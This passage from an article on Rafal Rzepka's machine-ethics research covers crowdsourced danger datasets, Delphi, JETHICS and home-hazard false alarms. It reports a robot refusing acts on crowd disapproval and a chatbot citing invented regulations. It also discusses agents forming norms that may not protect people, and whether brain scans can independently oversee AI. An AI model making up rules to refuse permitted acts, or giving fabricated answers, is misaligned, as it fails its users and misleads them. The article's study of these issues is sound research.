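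Eighteen crowdworkers then filled in the objects. Given "a child hits ___", a worker might write "a friend's cheek" for the dangerous version and "a tambourine" for the safe one. After the team removed duplicates and sentences that broke the rules, 3,165 sentences were left. Another 66 workers added circumstances to these without changing the original words, which produced 18,427 more sentences and brought the total to 21,592. Finally, 81 new workers rated the sentences from 1 (safe) to 7 (dangerous), with three ratings per sentence.

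The raters mostly agreed. The team dropped the sentences on which they differed most, which left 20,453, and trained several neural networks to predict the ratings. The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating:

Mean absolute error = sum of |prediction − rating| / number of sentences

BERT did best, with an error of 0.90 measured against the median of the three ratings. The best of the older networks had an error of 1.22, and based on the published distribution of ratings, a program that always answered 4 would be off by about 2.1. BERT also responded to context. It gave 2.1 to a man who punches a boxer in a trial lesson and 6.0 to a man who does so when drunk, compared with human ratings of 2 and 6.

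This was an advance on 50 sentences about hitting, but the test was easier than a robot's job would be. The workers had written each sentence to be either safe or dangerous, so only about 17% of the ratings were 3 or 4, and the team had removed the most disputed sentences before testing. It had also split the sentences into training and test sets by danger score, so variants of the same original sentence could appear in both. Danger is also only part of ethics, since stealing from a rich company may endanger nobody, while a surgeon endangers a patient for good reason. Judging danger suits the household robot that Rzepka had imagined in 2003 better than it suits a general moral judge.

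The second dataset put the acts into a sequence. Crowdworkers wrote about 8,800 five-sentence stories around dangerous and safe sentences from the first set. Researchers could use the stories to train a program to work out what leads to what. Two years later Rzepka, Dudzic and colleagues (2024) introduced *DanSto*, a set of more than 8,000 such stories with added alternative endings that were plausible but slightly less likely than the original ones. This is harder than the comparable English tests, which usually offer one right ending and one wrong one. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could already recognise sentences with swapped nouns 94% of the time without any training examples, while openly available Japanese models did poorly on the stories.

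### Doubts about language models

In July 2021, while the datasets were still in progress, Rzepka, Yuki Katsumata and Araki argued at a workshop on engineering morality that the language models of the time might not suit the "reverse engineering" of the moral wisdom of crowds. A model trained on the writing of millions of people should in principle have learned what they think is right, but extracting that knowledge is difficult.

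Rzepka gives several reasons for this doubt in his final report. He repeated his sentiment experiments in various languages using zero-shot classification, in which a model sorts texts without having seen examples of the task. The old word lists were more precise than this method, but they missed much more and could not handle longer descriptions of a situation. His more lasting concern was that language models had made machine learning harder to understand. When the blog program misjudged contraception, he could read the posts it had counted and see that some were about pets, whereas a neural network would have given him only the result. He proposed checking a model's output against stored knowledge and ordinary text, and warned that uncontrolled deep learning could make dangerous decisions.

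The second complaint has held up better than the first, which later models have made outdated. Russo, Nozza and colleagues wrote in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* in 2026 that little was still known about how closely language models match human moral judgements, although people increasingly ask the models for moral advice.

Rzepka also looked for a way to explain the models' judgments. At an AAAI symposium in March 2022 he compared zero-shot ethical classification of an act alone with classification that also took into account possible consequences generated by a program. The second method followed the blog program's procedure, with generated text in place of bloggers' experiences. Rzepka and Araki returned to the idea in a chapter of *Trolley Crash* (2024), edited by Wu, Salpukas and colleagues, where they presented the consequences as hints for understanding how a model reaches a moral decision.

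A generated consequence only hints at why a model judged an act as it did. If a model labels an act bad and generates the consequence that a child gets burnt, a person can check whether that is likely, but the verdict may have had some other basis. A generated consequence also lacks the authority of a blog post, whose writer may have witnessed what happened.

### Delphi and the objections to moral machines

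In October 2021 a much larger American project took up the approach that Rzepka had been defending since 2005. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* It was a language model trained at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, its judgements were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period.

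The gap supports Rzepka's view that training on web text alone does not make a model a good moral judge. But the paper's first version had reported 83.9% for GPT-3 after extensive prompting, so part of the gap may have come from how the researchers prompted the model.

Jiang and colleagues defended their choice much as Rzepka had defended his. They argued that scientists should not choose general moral principles to build into machines, because people have not agreed on them. They followed John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements. Rawls later added that a theory of justice and common opinion should each sometimes give way to the other. Delphi had no way for a theory of justice to correct common opinion, as its makers acknowledged, and Rzepka's program has the same gap.

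The main objection to both systems is that a description becomes a prescription once a machine acts on it. "Most people disapprove of this" is a finding about people, but a robot that refuses to do something for that reason treats the finding as a rule. Rzepka and Araki gave one answer in their 2015 paper, where they relied on the crowd to avoid committing their agent to a particular ethical theory. But the agent's one rule, which put the user's well-being first unless common sense overruled it, is already a moral position that needs defending.

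Rzepka has a better reply to the complaint that such systems are opaque. Anyone who doubted a verdict of Rzepka and Araki's 2012 program could look up the sentences behind it. Delphi learned from finished judgements, and a user could not trace an answer back to the people who made them. But inspecting the evidence does not settle who is responsible for a bad decision. The bloggers never agreed to advise a robot, so the 2005 question about the injured burglar is still unanswered.

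### Masashi Takeshita and bias against animals

Masashi Takeshita, who began a master's degree at Hokkaido in 2020 and a doctorate in 2022, brought an interest in philosophy to the laboratory and works on animal ethics as well as NLP. Takeshita and Rzepka first wrote together about gender bias in Japanese, and found that methods for detecting and reducing bias in English did not work well enough in Japanese.

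Unlike Rzepka, who had relied on popular opinion, Takeshita wanted to base a machine's moral judgments on normative theories. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2021) complained that most earlier research on moral AI had never been implemented, and proposed combining several models, each based on a different theory. Takeshita's later research fellowship was for a system that takes a weighted vote among such theories. Such a system can judge something wrong even if nearly everybody does it, which a system based on bloggers' opinions cannot. But somebody has to choose the theories and their weights, and Rzepka had turned to the crowd to avoid that choice.

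In 2023 Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki also published *JCommonsenseMorality*, a Japanese commonsense morality dataset of 13,975 sentences, because most existing datasets reflected the morals of English speakers. Other researchers enlarged it to 31,184 sentences in *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset* (2024). They hid the morally important part of a sentence and had a large language model replace it, much as Rzepka had tried to do with BERT. With a stronger model, the method worked well enough to raise the F-score of a system trained on the data from 0.837 to 0.857.

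Takeshita and Rzepka's work on speciesism, or discrimination against beings because of their species, is the most direct challenge to the wisdom of crowds from within Rzepka's own group. In 2022 they and Araki published a study of speciesist language and bias against animals in English masked language models, such as BERT. These models fill gaps in sentences, so researchers can compare the words they predict in a sentence about a pig with those in a sentence about a person. In a second paper, which Takeshita lists under 2024 and which appeared in a 2025 volume of *AI and Ethics*, Takeshita and Rzepka examined speciesism in NLP research itself.

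If speciesism is a prejudice, most people share it, so collecting more blogs would only confirm it. Even the blog program's test list included "eating a cow" as the milder counterpart of "killing a cow", although eating a cow requires killing it first. Blogs also contain no accounts from the animals themselves for such a program to learn from.

### Common sense that does not clash

In November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rzepka gave a panel talk at Keio University on whether large language models were sophisticated autocomplete tools or a big step towards AGI. A year later, he wrote an invited article for JSAI's journal, as part of a lecture series about how AI clashes with society, fits in and blends in. The article was about the future of research on "common sense that does not clash", and its subtitle described going from universal semantic primes to large-scale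 simulations of the real world.

Semantic primes are simple meanings, such as "good", "bad", "want" and "feel", which the linguist Anna Wierzbicka and her colleagues believe every language can express. Rzepka had held a KAKENHI grant of about $25,600 since 2022 to build a database of unspoken knowledge from these primes. A simulation could add facts to it that hardly anyone writes down, such as what happens when a child pushes a cup off a table. The primes might also help with the problem he had encountered in 2018. If every language has words for them, researchers could describe an act in the same terms in Japanese, Chinese and English before asking whether people judge it alike.

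## Associate professor and work on the values of AI agents, 2024–2026

Rzepka became an associate professor in 2024, after twenty years in junior posts. Hokkaido University dates his announcement to 1 September. He wrote on his university blog that he had turned down many offers while he waited, including full professorships on Honshu and Kyushu and the leadership of a language-processing group at a top-ten Japanese company. He expected to teach more, but he also expected the laboratory's administrative work to be divided more fairly, which would give him more time for research with people elsewhere.

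Kenji Araki had retired as head of the Language Media Laboratory that March. Rzepka helped to organise his farewell lecture on forty years of "engineering language", according to Hokkaido University's *Prof. Araki's last lecture* (2024). The lab does not name a successor on its home page. Rzepka probably runs it with Toshihiko Itoh, a specialist in spoken dialogue whom KAKEN lists as an associate professor at Hokkaido in the 2025 academic year.

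Rzepka became lead manager of SIG-AGI, the JSAI group on artificial general intelligence, in 2024. The PALGAIT project (Philosophical Applications and Its Limits in Generative AI Technology) began the same year and runs until 2028. Hokkaido University lists its funding as an EU-Spain grant. Rzepka's partners on the project include the philosophers Jordi Vallverdú and Lorenzo Magnani.

### Language models and readable concepts

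Rzepka explained his view of language models to a general audience in *AIの進化* (2025) ("The Evolution of AI"), a column in his faculty's newsletter of 28 March 2025. He thought AGI would not be easy to reach, although ChatGPT's fluency had persuaded many people that it was close. His reason was that language models depend entirely on language and human intelligence does not. He cited Evelina Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. People without language can still play games, calculate and reason.

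Fedorenko's patients show that people can think without language, but a program trained on language might still learn to think in a different way. Rzepka also acknowledged that developers had begun to train models on more than text.

He had a personal stake in the subject, because he had proposed the internet as a source of moral values at a symposium in 2005. Others there predicted that a program that learned this way would start stealing things and selling them. Twenty years later, he wrote that language models took the same approach and recognised unethical acts, such as hitting someone in a pub, better than his early program had. Their success only partly supports his proposal, because the models' makers also paid people to teach them which answers were good. Rzepka complained that these people were not experts, did not check facts and tended to prefer answers that looked good. He also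 saw a Western bias in the process and mentioned a study in which a model wrongly suggested that a kiss was a suitable greeting in Japan.

He still complained mainly that nobody could trace a language model's mistakes to their cause, and he gave a new example of a mistake he could trace. His own program had once judged stealing a car to be 24% good. He saw at once from the log that the cause was too many blogs about *Grand Theft Auto*, a video game in which players steal cars. If 24% was the share of positive words, the 2015 version would still have called the theft bad, since its cutoff was a third. He thought deep learning might yet be remembered as both a revolution and an engineering failure.

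Researchers can, however, partly examine a language model's internal workings. Six months later, Takuto Sato and Rzepka presented work on where in a language model the distinction between danger and safety first appears. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate calculations into words. This method may locate a judgement within the network, but it cannot identify the blog post that caused the judgement.

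In *Whose Signal Is It?*, Sato and Rzepka (2026) also examined whether brain scans could provide an outside check on an AI system. This comparison requires translating the scans into the system's own internal representation. They used scans of four people and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP alone accounted for about three quarters of the variation between images in the brain-based measure, and the remainder explained almost nothing more. Scans translated into the representation of the system being tested therefore do not automatically provide independent oversight of it.

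Rzepka and Akihiko Obayashi, an engineering professor at Hokkaido, were developing a chatbot to advise researchers on export controls. When they connected it to a powerful language model, it gave fluent answers that cited invented regulations. The model's knowledge of other countries' laws seemed to override the Japanese documents.

Two months after the column, Rzepka proposed an alternative in *Toward Safer World and Agent Modeling with Natural Semantic Metalanguage-based Controlled Cognition* (2025), presented at JSAI's annual conference. He argued that training on massive datasets and then paying people to teach safe behaviour was inefficient and unsustainable, and that its safety remained uncertain. He wanted agents to acquire knowledge as concepts that people can read.

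The Natural Semantic Metalanguage, which Wierzbicka developed with Cliff Goddard, offers one set of such concepts. It consists of about 65 semantic primes, which Rzepka had already chosen for his database, and a simple grammar for combining them. The primes include "someone", "body", "happen", "touch", "bad", "if", "because" and "can". Linguists use them to paraphrase more complicated words, so that no definition depends on a word that itself needs defining.

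As an invented example, suppose that a robot sees a knife beside a child. In primes, its knowledge might read: "If this thing touches this someone's body, something bad can happen to this body." The same sentence would also apply to broken glass or a hot stove. If the robot took the knife away, a person could read in its records what it had believed and concluded, so a mistake such as taking a plastic toy for a real knife would be easy to find.

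Rzepka hypothesized the benefit to explainability, which depends heavily on how the robot turns a camera image into a word such as "touch". A neural network would probably have to do this, so the robot's perception would be opaque even if its reasoning was not. The records would also be misleading if something other than the sentences in them determined what the robot did. Linguists dispute whether every language has all the primes, but this matters less here because a household robot needs a small, clear vocabulary, not necessarily a universal one.

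### JETHICS

While Rzepka was looking for an alternative to language models, he was also testing them on Japanese morality. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) introduced a test of 77,896 Japanese examples, modelled on an English one called ETHICS. Four of its five categories come from moral and political philosophy. Utilitarianism judges acts by the well-being they produce, deontology by duties, and virtue ethics by the character they express, while justice concerns fair treatment. The fifth, commonsense morality, follows no particular theory.

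| Category | What the model judges | Examples | Agreement (kappa) | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether an act is acceptable | 19,963 | 0.74 | 0.943 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations brings more well-being | 19,529 | 0.18 | 0.934 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether an act shows a given trait | 19,920 | 0.59 | 0.445 |
| Deontology: role | Whether a duty fits a role | 4,940 | 0.78 | 0.876 |
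| Deontology: request | Whether an excuse justifies refusing a request | 3,008 | 0.61 | 0.532 |
| Justice: desert | Whether a reason shows that someone deserves something | 5,276 | 0.61 | 0.728 |
| Justice: impartiality | Whether a reason justifies special treatment | 5,260 | 0.78 | 0.532 |

In one example, an exam invigilator concludes that he should sing during the exam, which does not fit his role. In another, someone asks a man to take the minutes because he is left-handed, which is no reason to single him out.

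Crowdworkers wrote the examples and labelled them. Three or four other workers then checked each label, the majority decided, and the team excluded examples on which opinion was split. The answers therefore still came from crowdworkers, although philosophers' theories shaped the questions. Takeshita and Rzepka warn that a label does not make an act right or wrong, particularly when so few people have voted on it.

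Kappa measures how much the checkers agreed beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If checkers agree 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. JETHICS had an overall kappa of 0.61, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism, probably because the workers judged by their own ideas of well-being. Takeshita and Rzepka argue that this does not compromise the quality of the data, since they removed the examples with significant disagreement. But removing them also made the category easier, which may help explain why GPT-4o scored 0.934 on it despite the workers' disagreement.

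They tested each model on 1,000 examples per category and included eight solved examples in the prompt. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 0.713, and the July 2024 version of the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.508. The best Japanese model, llm-jp with 13 billion parameters, reached 0.497. Random guessing would give 0.183. These scores are for 2024 models and are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

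GPT-4o's average also makes it look worse than it was. In virtue ethics, deontology and justice, a model earned a point only if it judged every sentence in a related group correctly. Random guessing in virtue ethics would succeed about once in 32 times, which implies five sentences per group. A model that judged each sentence correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time. GPT-4o's score of 0.445 is therefore compatible with fairly good judgement of single sentences.

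Some of GPT-4o's errors reflected gaps in its knowledge of Japan. It accepted singing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and making a daughter a garlic stir-fry for lunch before her date. Both acts are more tactless than immoral. Other errors were unrelated to culture. It judged "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer" to be wrong, presumably because it missed the word "without".

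### False alarms in the home

A household robot can do a lot of good just by noticing that a stove is on or a glass is broken. Rzepka's column had mentioned vision models that missed a boiling kettle in a child's room. Binghao Wang and Rzepka (2026) studied the opposite mistake, false alarms, in *SafeSight*, a paper for a conference in November 2026. They used AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors, and 33 hazard templates to create 891 dangerous scenes, and added 356 safe ones. They tested 12 openly available models in 22 configurations, with text, images or both.

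Existing tests relied mainly on recall, here the share of dangerous scenes that a model recognises. A model that calls everything dangerous has perfect recall. Wang and Rzepka therefore also measured how often the models were wrong about safe scenes:

False-alarm rate = safe scenes called dangerous / all safe scenes

Five of the 22 configurations recognised at least 96% of the dangerous scenes but had false-alarm rates between 87% and 99%. An F-score can be high despite such frequent false alarms. A program that always answered "dangerous" would have a precision of 891 / 1,247, or 0.71, and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.83. Rzepka's early tests of the blog program had a similar weakness.

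When Wang and Rzepka added simulated sensor noise, the false-alarm rate for inputs that included text rose from 43% to 77%. The models also often failed to name the hazard. Even on dangerous scenes they had flagged correctly, they scored no higher than about 0.60 for identifying it, although the scoring relied on keywords and may have missed some good answers. An extra verification step roughly halved the false alarms of two models that process images and also improved their F-scores. A false alarm is much less serious than a burnt child, but people soon ignore a robot that raises the alarm in nearly every safe room.

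Wording can change a judgement as much as noise can. In *Mutual Shaping Needs a Third Term*, a talk in Sapporo on 16 October 2026, Rzepka described a system that judged the same domestic scenes twice, once from a robot's position and once from a complete inventory of the room. When the inventory listed a broken window as "altered", the system no longer detected any danger. When it listed a switched-on stove as "left running", the system detected danger where it had detected none before. Neither method captured earlier events, such as somebody forgetting to turn off a tap.

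This result raises a difficulty for Rzepka's plan to describe the world in semantic primes. Primes would prevent "altered" from replacing "broken", because the description would have to state what could happen to someone who touched the window. But the robot's judgement would still depend on which facts the description included.

### Different experiences, different values

Over the same period Rzepka became interested in how values might develop among AI systems. In August 2025 he joined Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AGI researcher, and four others in a report and panel discussion at SIG-AGI on emergent machine ethics, meaning the norms that AI systems form as they interact with one another and with people, rather than rules that designers write in advance. If agents come to deal mostly with other agents, their norms may differ from those their makers intended, and may not protect people.

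Rzepka and Yamakawa were also among the eight editors of the proceedings of a workshop at AAAI's annual conference in Singapore in January 2026. The proceedings included the JETHICS paper, and their title contained the phrase "from formal methods to emergent machine ethics". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving what a program can and cannot do. They are difficult to combine with emergent norms because someone must state a rule before anyone can prove that an agent obeys it.

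Rzepka's forthcoming paper, *Trained Experience versus Prompted Personas*, is listed for a December workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He observes that researchers usually treat alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, as convergence on one fixed set of values. He wanted to see whether a population of agents could keep different values. All his agents shared one unchanged language model. He gave each agent a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, and trained each adapter on a different selection of Japanese stories, without any task or reward.

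He then used novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects candidates that differ from the others rather than those that do well at a task. For comparison, he gave an untrained model a series of personas, which are descriptions of the person it should play.

| Group of agents | Spread |
|---|---|
| Trained on the same stories | 2.86 |
| Personas only, no training | 4.63 |
| Trained on different stories | 5.06 |
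| Trained on different stories, after six generations of novelty search | 7.65 |

The spread measures how far the agents in a group diverge from one another. Rzepka's abstract gives no unit for it, so readers can use the numbers to rank the groups but not to tell how differently two agents would behave in a kitchen. The first row shows the variation that training produces by chance.

Rzepka contrasts 7.65 for training on different stories with 4.63 for prompted personas, and concludes that prompting cannot fully replicate the effect of experience. But the higher figure comes after six rounds of selection for difference. Without that selection, training gave 5.06, only about 9% more than the personas. Unless the personas went through a similar search, much of the gap may be due to selection rather than experience. The gap also depends on the personas used, since richer ones based on real people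 produced more spread than simple synthetic ones.

The differences between the agents largely carried over to JETHICS and changed little when agents exchanged experiences directly. Agents trained on stories from people matched human judgements of safety better than agents trained on synthetic stories. This may be the most important result for Rzepka's older work, because it supports his belief that a machine should learn from what people have written.

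Rzepka has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, on how to use that writing. "Mr. Internet" and the blog program both averaged many people's views. The new agents each learn from part of the material, and he tries to preserve their differences. This avoids treating a minority's view as an error, but it gives up the safety that he claimed in 2005 came from averaging many people. An agent that learns mostly from text about cruelty may learn to accept it. A vote among the agents would reduce that risk, but it would again let the majority override minority views.

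The method also conflicts with his call for readable concepts. A researcher can list the stories an agent was trained on, but its values are in the adapter's weights, so nobody can look up the reason for a judgement the way Rzepka did with *Grand Theft Auto*.

In the Sapporo talk, Rzepka interpreted the experiment philosophically: "Sedimented history individuates more than attributed traits do." He meant that what an agent has been through makes it more distinct than a character somebody assigns to it. He was responding to Tanaka, Shimada and Miyahara, who argued in 2026 that a person's body and life story shape each other, while a culture's dominant stories limit the result from outside. Rzepka thinks these inherited stories are part of the process itself. He hopes to build safer agents by basing them on bodies and histories instead of assigned traits.

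The word "history" overstates what fine-tuning on stories gives the agents, which were trained on accounts of people leaving stoves on but have never left one on themselves. The experiment also shows only that training agents on different stories makes them differ, not that it makes them safe. Rzepka had already asked in his newsletter column whether robot makers would rely on one internationally agreed "mother model" or let each person adjust a personal assistant. He also asked how responsible people who choose their own assistant are when the underlying model overrides their preferences.
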